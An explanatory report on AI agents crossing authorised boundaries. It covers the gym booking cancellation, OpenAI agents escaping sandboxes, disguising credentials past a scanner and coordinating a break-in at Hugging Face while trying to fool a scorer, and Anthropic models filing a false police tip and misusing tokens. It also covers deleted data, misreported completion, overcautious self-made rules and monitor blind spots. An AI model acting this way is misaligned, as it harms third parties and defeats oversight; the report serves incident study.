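# When AI agents cross boundaries unasked: what has been observed and how it is assessed

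## What it means for an AI agent to cross a boundary

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, to work towards a goal over many steps. Its authorised scope is the set of systems and data it may use and actions it may take, as decided by the people responsible for it. An agent crosses a boundary when it acts outside that scope. In 2025 and 2026, developers, government institutes and private users reported agents that used credentials nobody had given them, entered systems outside their task, or published information they were told to keep private. Assessing such an incident means establishing what the agent did, whether anybody asked for it, why it happened and how much it matters.

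A minor case from Melbourne illustrates most of the difficulties. Andrew Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products, used OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model, in his case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to a person's accounts and messaging apps. In April 2026 he asked it to book him into popular classes at his gym. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report, the agent told him that it had reserved places months ahead, against the gym's rules. Bird then asked whether it could also move him up from fourth place on a class waiting list. The agent replied that it had found a security flaw, tried cancelling the reservation of the member who was first on the list, and succeeded, which moved Bird up to third. He told it to undo the cancellation, but it could not. At his request, it then wrote a warning to the maker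 of the booking software.

The member who lost their place would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. Nobody has publicly identified that member, and IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* found no sign that anyone had told them why their booking disappeared.

The story became public on 10 August 2026 through the broadcaster ABC News, and nearly all of it rests on what Bird told and showed its reporters. In his own April post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote only that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, not that it had done so. He has since deleted the post. The Australian technology magazine Information Age reported considerable public doubt about the story because of his job. The main evidence that a stranger lost a place is therefore the agent's own message, and such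 messages can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed agents on the same OpenClaw software for two weeks and found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted it. Bird's account may well be right. The booking system's log could confirm it, but the booking software's maker told ABC News that it does not discuss security matters, as Men's Fitness reports.

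### How an agent works and what record it leaves

A chat assistant could have told Bird when booking opened, but an agent can make the booking because a program around the model carries out the actions the model requests. The program sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far. The model writes back either a reply to the user or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as open a page, run a command or send a message. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. A tool is anything the model can operate this way. The loop can run through many steps before a person looks at any of them, and Bird learned of the cancellation only after the agent had made it.

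The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. OpenClaw assembles it from several files containing the agent's persona, its operating instructions and a profile of the user, and gives it to the model at every turn. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent can edit these files itself. An investigator who reads them a week after an incident may therefore see different text from what the model received at the time.

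A sandbox is a computing environment that its builders mean to close off from other systems. Shapira and colleagues gave each of their agents an isolated virtual machine because OpenClaw, when run on a personal computer, can by default reach every file, credential and service there. Bird's agent was working on a live booking system with real members.

An investigator most wants the transcript, which records the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results of one agent run. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text that the model writes before it acts, and it may not show the real causes of the action. The messages that ABC News quoted from the gym case are a different kind of evidence, because the agent wrote them to Bird afterwards to explain itself.

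When Shapira and colleagues write that an agent "believed" or "refused" something, they say they mean only its observable behaviour and its reports about itself, and are making no claim about inner experience. "Decided" and "tried" are best read the same way wherever they describe an agent.

### Barriers, instructions and expectations

The limit that an agent crosses may be a technical barrier, a stated instruction or an unstated expectation.

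A technical barrier is a control meant to make an action impossible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a related case inside OpenAI in which a model both broke a stated instruction and got past a technical barrier. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and used it to open a public request on the code-sharing site GitHub instead.

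The gym case is an example of an unstated expectation. No account mentions an instruction to leave other members' reservations alone, and few people would think to give one. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* calls such expectations the implicit boundaries that humans take for granted.

The distinction matters because showing that a boundary was crossed takes different evidence in each case. Breaking through a working barrier usually takes several deliberate steps, which tend to leave traces. When the boundary is a stated instruction, an investigator can compare the instruction with the action. When it is an unstated expectation, people can disagree about what was obvious, and they tend to find things more obvious after the harm than before it.

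The gym's booking window falls between these kinds. IBTimes UK reports that the website showed members a limit that the underlying system did not enforce, so an agent working directly with that system met no obstacle. That did not mean the agent had permission. Bird could give it only the rights he had himself, which covered only his own bookings, so even his explicit approval would not have brought the cancellation of another member's place within scope.

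### Mistake, misuse, injection and overreach

AI agents can cross boundaries for different reasons, though news reports tend to describe every such event as an agent "going rogue". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reviewed the disclosures of July and August 2026 and concluded that the incidents had materially different causes and that conflating them would lead to the wrong remedy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, planted text hijacks it, or the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. Classifying real-world incidents requires a fifth category, misuse, where the goal belongs to a person.

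An honest mistake is an action that would have been within scope if the agent's understanding of the facts had been correct. Anthropic found a possible example when it reviewed its own security tests. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet, and Claude treated the real companies' systems it reached as part of the exercise. According to IST, however, in one of these runs Claude reasoned that the action would be "not okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. A mistake is less innocent when the agent has raised the right doubt and argued itself out of it than when it never had any reason to doubt.

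Misuse means that a person wanted the out-of-scope result and used the agent to get it. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry with machine-written text in a public incident monitor, classifies the gym case as misuse. The label fits badly, because Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's place and no report describes him asking for it. However, when he asked about the waiting list, the agent had already told him that it had got round the booking window, a detail most retellings omit. Asking a tool that has just bypassed one rule whether it can also move you up a queue is some encouragement, but it falls well short of telling the tool to do it.

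In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* gives the example of a hidden prompt on a web page that could lead an agent to reveal its user's personal data. To the user, this can look just like an agent acting on its own initiative. Nothing in the accounts of the gym case suggests prompt injection.

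The remaining case is overreach, in which an agent knowingly goes out of scope. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, catalogues incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and scores deception, meaning steps to avoid detection or conceal what the agent did, separately. "Knowingly" needs an observable meaning to apply to a machine. A workable one is that, before the model acted, the transcript showed the limit in the model's instructions, the results it had read or its own reasoning.

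Judging by the published messages, the cancelled reservation looks more like overreach than a mistake, though the agent's reasoning before the cancellation could change that reading. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes the agent's apology, in which it wrote that it should have "used a dry-run approach rather than a live call". A dry run is a rehearsal that changes nothing, so the apology implies that the agent meant to check whether a cancellation was possible and carelessly carried one out. But the agent's first message identified the reservation as belonging to another person on the list and presented the result to Bird as progress. The apology also came after he had objected, when a language model would naturally apologize. The case would score low on METR's other scale, since the agent volunteered what it had done.

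### What "emergent" and "curious" can mean

Writers often call behaviour of this sort emergent, and the word has three senses that call for different evidence.

In the first, an act is emergent if nothing in the prompt asked for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in August 2026 that an agent in one of its cyber tests had invented online identities and used them to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. According to IST, AISI called this the first time that risks of autonomy and deception had appeared clearly in a real-world setting "without specific prompting". Confirming that claim requires seeing the prompts, and IST lists their wording among its open questions. The doubt is reasonable, because Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that some of AISI's prompts were misconfigured. It adds that in some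 runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, which a faulty prompt does not so easily explain.

In the second sense, an act is emergent if the developers did not intend it when they trained the model. Reading the prompt does not show whether they did. The Decoder suggests that training on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string, may make such conduct especially likely in cyber tests. If so, AISI's agent did something that nobody had asked for during the test but that its training had encouraged in another setting.

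The third sense covers behaviour that arises only when many agents interact, so testing one agent alone cannot reveal it. Axios reports that, before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents discovered they could leave messages for later agents and began swapping credentials and strategies without human direction.

The removal of the gym member was emergent in the first sense but not in the third. There is little evidence on the second. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies usually reject such behaviour. This would suggest that their developers train against it, but the article gives no figures. The word "emergent", used without qualification, is best kept for behaviour that no instruction called for and that the developers did not intend. Behaviour is "prompted" if it was requested or clearly invited by the operator,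 or in the instructions or persona file.

"Curious" can also describe two kinds of behavior. Instrumental exploration is looking for information because it may help with the task. Intrinsic curiosity is seeking information for its own sake, and machine-learning researchers have formal measures of it. Bird's agent had an obvious use for what it learned about the booking system, so its search appears to have been instrumental. IST interprets the summer's larger incidents in a similar way, saying the agents seemed fixed on completing the task at hand, or on appearing to complete it, rather than on any broader goal. IST based that judgment on published accounts and did not run experiments on the models.

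### The questions an assessor asks

Whether an agent crossed a boundary depends on what the people responsible had allowed, so that must be settled first. Bird wrote that he had given the agent permission to act on his behalf inside a real system. A permission that broad shows much about what the agent was able to do but very little about what it was entitled to do.

The next step is to establish what happened, using records that the agent did not write where these exist. Retellings soon differ from the original account. IBTimes UK reported that the agent took the first place in the queue on Bird's behalf, while the agent itself wrote that he was third.

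The assessor then asks who or what prompted the action. Answering this requires the exact words of the request, the standing instructions and whatever the agent read during the task. In the gym case, the answer depends heavily on how Bird phrased his question about the waiting list, but the published accounts mostly paraphrase it.

Why the agent acted as it did is a separate and harder question. It is easy to invent a plausible motive after the event. One day after the ABC report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, described the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026). The term describes the pattern well enough, but not its cause. Finding out which part of the instructions, training or situation produced it requires changing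 those parts and running the agent again.

A single case, however well documented, cannot show how often agents cross boundaries. Estimating that requires knowing how many similar requests ended without incident. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that failures exist, not to estimate rates. They also report that most of the time their agents did not press ahead on their own, but asked their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously.

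The last question is how serious the incident was, and the scales for judging this measure different things. Judged by harm done, the gym case is trivial, though the agent could not reverse it. METR grades an incident by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop it. IBTimes UK notes that the three offences that might apply under Australian criminal law all require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Bird had asked only for a place in a class.

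## How incidents are found, and what has been found in everyday use

Assessors can ask these questions only about incidents that somebody has noticed. Bird learned of the cancelled gym booking because the agent told him. If it hadn't, he would have had a better place in the queue and no reason to look further. Most known incidents were found in one of four ways: a user or victim noticed something wrong, a second model read the agent's transcripts, a developer searched its old records, or outsiders gathered public reports. Each method finds some kinds of incident far better than others, so the known cases partly reflect where people have looked.

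### What users and victims notice

Lost data is the easiest thing for a user to notice. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing more without his permission. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin described the events on X as they happened, and Replit's chief executive apologised. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites the case as one that surfaced first on X and forced Replit to update its agent.

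Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience with OpenClaw in February 2026. She asked her agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting messages and carried on when she told it from her phone to stop, so she ran to the computer and stopped it there. She said the inbox was so large that the program had condensed the earlier conversation to make room and dropped her instruction in the process. If she is right, the model no longer had that instruction when it began deleting, and the incident started as a mistake. But the lost instruction does not explain why the agent kept deleting after she set a new limit by telling it to stop.

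Outages are also hard to miss, though people may disagree about the cause. In December 2025, a cost-reporting service in Amazon's cloud business was down for about 13 hours in one Chinese region. Employees told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied in February 2026 that this was user error. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual commands. The two accounts are compatible, because the permissions explain how the agent was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to.

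Lemkin and Yue were ordinary customers or private users, and Amazon's engineers were using their own company's product at work. In all three cases, something people needed disappeared. When an agent sends a message it should not have sent, nothing disappears, and even the recipient may not notice anything wrong.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The model was being tested, and its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, as Anderson reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed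 Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. The model therefore crossed an unstated limit, though one few people would dispute. Anthropic's provisional reading of the transcript is that Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone, which may well be right, although a detective could not have distinguished the tip from a genuine one.

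The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, which prevented the harm but also meant that nobody reviewed it. The department had the false tip in its records for 81 days and found it only after Anthropic called. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

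Users can also notice that something is wrong and misread it. In late November 2026 several customers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch, describes the complaint of Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating start-up Keeper.AI. He alleged that Claude had secretly added rules to disregard users' preferences about skin tone and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ, and he published excerpts from his logs. Another founder, Pietro Schirano, said that Claude models tried to sabotage AI research tasks at every stage and admitted it when he challenged them. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, objected that such admissions prove nothing, because the model nearly always apologises after a session has gone badly, even if its decision was right.

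Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone. He blamed excessive caution, saying that Claude makes up rules for itself during long tasks and then follows them too strictly. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Anthropic had seen this in its own work and asked customers for their session identifiers to investigate individual cases. The report gives two reasons why customers might have been suspicious. For two days in June 2026, Anthropic had applied hidden restrictions to some requests about building frontier language models. In Anthropic's own tests on open research tasks, a new model, Mythos 5.2, also stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions.

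Kozloski's alleged rule would count as unprompted whether the cause was caution or something worse, because nobody had asked for it. A customer who has only excerpts and an apology cannot determine which cause it was, because that takes the full session record and probably some reruns.

### A second model that reads the transcript

Agents write far more text than people have time to read, so developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read it. A monitor can read the text while the agent is running, when there is still time to stop the agent, or go through the transcript afterwards.

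OpenAI built a monitor of the first kind after trouble with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model described earlier that got out of its sandbox to post on GitHub. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released the model to a limited group inside the company. The GitHub post came from an internal evaluation in which the task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Contest entrants were instructed to submit their results on GitHub, and the model followed that instruction instead of OpenAI's instruction to use only Slack. The conflicting instructions help explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it broke through the sandbox to get there. Earlier models failed to find a way out and gave up on posting.

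The harm was small but irreversible. The post disclosed a training technique that the model had developed, and although OpenAI closed the request quickly, other contestants had already read the post. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

In a second case, the same model found that other systems had solved its problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to get them from the servers that ran the evaluation, but a scanner blocked the credential it was using. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

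OpenAI concluded from such cases that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because each action can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result of the whole sequence. It paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole run so far for signs that the agent is getting around a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

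To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives no figures, and it warns that a replayed model does not always misbehave in the same way again. Its examples of low severity are also debatable. In one, the model looked for a missing resource and tried, unsuccessfully and without good reason, to log in to other OpenAI employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to shut down, and only a time-out prevented that. Both actions would look worse if they had succeeded, so the low rating seems to depend a good deal on luck.

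Anthropic has reported a weakness in monitors that read an agent's reasoning. It tested several safeguards on the three cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July 2026. The new monitors that block actions while the agent is running reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. But the monitors that read reasoning after the event missed the incident Anthropic considers most serious, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real people were at risk. Reasoning text helps a monitor identify the purpose of a series of innocent-looking steps, but it can also lead the monitor to accept the agent's mistaken conclusions.

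A monitor also can't catch incidents in runs it isn't connected to. After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of agent use inside the company, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Before that, an agent's work on an ordinary task may have gone unreviewed by anyone except the employee who assigned it.

### Searching old records

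A developer that has kept its transcripts can search them later for incidents that everyone missed at the time. Anthropic did so after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered the systems of a real organisation. According to Fortune (2026), the search covered the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

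That description turned out to be wrong. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search its records, and they had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Its staff found the set in August while gathering files for an independent investigation by METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, the earliest of the four.

The first scan missed the fourth incident because the incident was not in the 141,006 transcripts searched. Even experts rereading those transcripts more carefully would not have found it. Outsiders could not tell from that figure that anything was missing, because it counted only what Anthropic had searched, not everything there was to search. The omission came to light during an unrelated job of assembling files.

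Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, logs from training environments, and logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

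The result is reassuring about further break-ins at outside organisations during those runs, because most of them would probably have left a web or network address in the transcript. It is much weaker evidence about agents that overstepped without touching the internet. For example, an agent that deleted a colleague's files on an internal machine could have left nothing for the first stage to flag, and no model read the 472 million unflagged transcripts in the second stage.

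Finding the four known incidents again is also a limited test of the scan. A scan that caught only half of all serious incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search, so they were an easier test than an incident of an unfamiliar kind would have been.

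The scan was also limited to the records in the collection. Anthropic mentions testing and training records but not customers' sessions, so despite its size, the scan was not a check on everyday use.

On 9 October 2026, a month after announcing that 481 million transcripts had yielded four incidents, Anthropic disclosed a batch of lesser ones in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It said these had "minimal real-world impact". One was the Philadelphia tip, discovered in late September. That discovery does not contradict the earlier announcement, whether or not the run was among the 481 million, because the announcement covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity" and did not claim to rule out smaller ones.

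The table gives the other main cases, with details from Search Engine Journal and from Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

| Setting and model | Request | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Test, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fill in a government form and stop before the final submission | Submitted it several times, expecting one more confirmation page |
| Test, unreleased research model | Fill in a practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form on the real website when the copy did not load or the model had closed it by accident |
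| Test, Claude Mythos 5 | Work out where a photograph was taken | Used access tokens from a local government's property map to query the map's server directly |
| Test, Claude Mythos Preview | Run calculations with a university's public analysis tool | Hit an error, then used a flaw in the university's server to run commands there and finish the calculations |
| Internal use by an Anthropic researcher, Claude Mythos 5 | Not published | Used a token that a state agency's dashboard gives every visitor to query a database without paying the usual fee |

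Several models also used link-shortening services to get round a length limit that Anthropic places on some of its web-reading tools to block attacks.

These are different kinds of event. Haiku's early submissions broke a stated instruction, but they were an honest mistake if the model really expected another page. The research model was given a practice form and used the real one instead, several times within one evaluation. *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report in The Insider citing Bloomberg, says that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website and that nobody processed them. This is probably one of the two form cases. Anthropic has not confirmed it, because it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request.

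The dashboard is the only case in the table from ordinary work, and it is the least clear-cut. The agency's website sent the token to anyone who opened the page, so the model didn't have to break through any barrier. But the agency charged for that data, and a person who found the same gap would probably have guessed that it was an oversight.

Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description fits the property map and university server cases well, but not the murder tip, where Claude faced no obstacle and the problem was that it carried out an example task on a live police website.

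Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. On the same day, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, US officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties and fix the problems. But a company can only report what it has found, and Anthropic was itself unaware of what had happened for most of the time that the Philadelphia police were.

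OpenAI has also looked back for incidents and published the results, but much less is known about them. Anderson mentions six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The Insider adds that its agents had interacted in unforeseen ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. In the most serious case, one of its agents hacked a health data portal in Australia, for which OpenAI apologised in September. Geo News calls the hack the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website. None of these accounts describes the agent's task or specifies whether it was working for a customer, in training or in a test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hack was an exercise that went wrong or something that could happen to any user.

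### What outsiders can collect

People outside the companies sometimes detect an agent directly. The Insider reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. This kind of evidence is limited because an outsider may see what arrived at a website but not who sent the agent or what its instructions were.

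More often, outsiders collect what others have already made public. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor do this, drawing heavily on news reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London point out that journalists favour stories that are new, emotional or involve measurable harm. An agent that quietly ignores an instruction during a programming job is unlikely to make the news. Entries can also take weeks or months to appear.

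The researchers instead searched X for posts in which users showed what an AI system had done, either in a screenshot or through a link to the conversation. Links are better evidence because a user cannot alter the linked conversation, while anyone can fake a screenshot. But screenshots capture work done on a command line, where many agents operate.

The search ran from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want, or of related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. A score of 5 required clear evidence, with a mundane explanation being less plausible, and 895 posts scored 5 or higher. The researchers then merged posts about the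 same event, which left 698 incidents.

The incidents cluster at the bottom of that range. By the researchers' count, 516 of them, nearly three quarters, scored exactly 5, which by their definition means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8, a case in which an agent publicly shamed a volunteer who had rejected its code, and none scored 9. To check the scoring, the researchers had two reviewers rate 52 posts by hand. Claude agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), which shows that it applies the scale much as a person would. But the researchers had picked those posts to include clear examples of each behaviour, so the check cannot show how many of the 698 incidents are genuine.

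Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that some reports may be false. They compare their collection to the British scheme through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines, where a cluster of reports is worth investigating even though no single report is reliable. That seems the right way to use the collection, but the qualification is easily lost in retelling. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), another machine-written entry in its monitor, says the study "documented" "nearly 700 real-world cases". The monitor also gives the whole study a single entry, so anyone counting entries would count 698 reported incidents as one.

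This is the only one of the four approaches that has looked at many companies' products as customers use them, but it still depends on a user noticing something, finding it alarming and posting about it on X. The OECD's summary singles out deleted emails and deleted files, which are the kinds of harm such a search would be expected to find.

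## Reconstructing what the agents did: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A complaint, an alert or a flagged transcript gives an assessor a starting point, but working out everything that happened is a separate job. That job was huge after the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents had left more text than any team could read.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while the company was testing how well they could hack. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day. It was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI's technical report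 is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The outside report is more useful to anyone who has to reconstruct what agents did, because it explains how the investigators reached their findings and where they went wrong on the way.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had reached its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials on an internal server, but at first nobody at OpenAI connected the two events. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials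 while responding to the intrusion, and had seen the name of OpenAI's server in its records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) pieces these dates together from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, which OpenAI's technical report lists. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on the server that supplies software packages to agents in their sandboxes, and a team inside OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test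 did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The security team then found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. The team closed that route and rebuilt the server. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the message board meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The rebuilt server started empty, so the agents could no longer read the old messages. OpenAI says it kept the old server's storage, but Wijk and colleagues worked only with messages from after the rebuild and saw just one transcript from before it. The public account of the weeks before 7 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

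### A test with tasks nobody could solve

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a hidden string that proves the break-in worked. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible as set, because the specified flaw cannot lead to the flag. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited.

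OpenAI's own check gave a lower figure of 198 tasks, or 22%, for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. The figure may be lower because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, even if a model had reached it by a route the task did not allow. The trouble began with these 198 unsolved tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Only about 1,200 of them took part in the message board. Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, running without the filters that normally block hacking requests. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not plan to release it. OpenAI found that agents allowed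 to reason longer were more likely to join the board.

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But all the agents fetched software from the same package server, where an agent looking for a way around an impossible task could see traces of other agents doing the same.

### From a request for help to a break-in

One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had to attack a decompression program through a particular flaw. Over several hours, it worked out that the flaw could never reveal the flag, because the program discarded the data the flaw affected. It had also noticed that it could store short pieces of text on the package server, where others would see them. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

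Within the first hour, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task from public information, and another later confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so an agent that submitted a calculated flag would have passed. But some agents had read the benchmark's research paper and concluded from it that a scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They described any agent that had seen a calculated flag as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it.

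Most of what the agents did next was an attempt to fool a check that did not exist. On the morning of 9 July, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the second agent became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. Hundreds of agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions, or interfere with the scoring. Some experiments could wreck the run of the agent that tried them, so the organisers recruited agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard to go through with it.

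Hugging Face began as a side project for the agents. PHASEONE10841 had noticed a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at a similar test, and it asked whether anyone had credentials. On the morning of 10 July an agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return data that should have stayed private. After another agent repeated this and posted the result, hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined in. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's production servers, and from there the group spread through the company's systems.

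By then about 700 agents were taking part, and roughly 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. About 95% of the attackers ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all showed an interest in how the scorer worked.

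At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs, but they do not know what it was. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had by then run commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access in more than one group of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI points out that none of this improved any scores, because the scorer had never required what the agents were looking for.

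OpenAI noticed nothing for another six days. During that time, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster, which set off the alert of 19 July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this activity.

### Matching messages to agents

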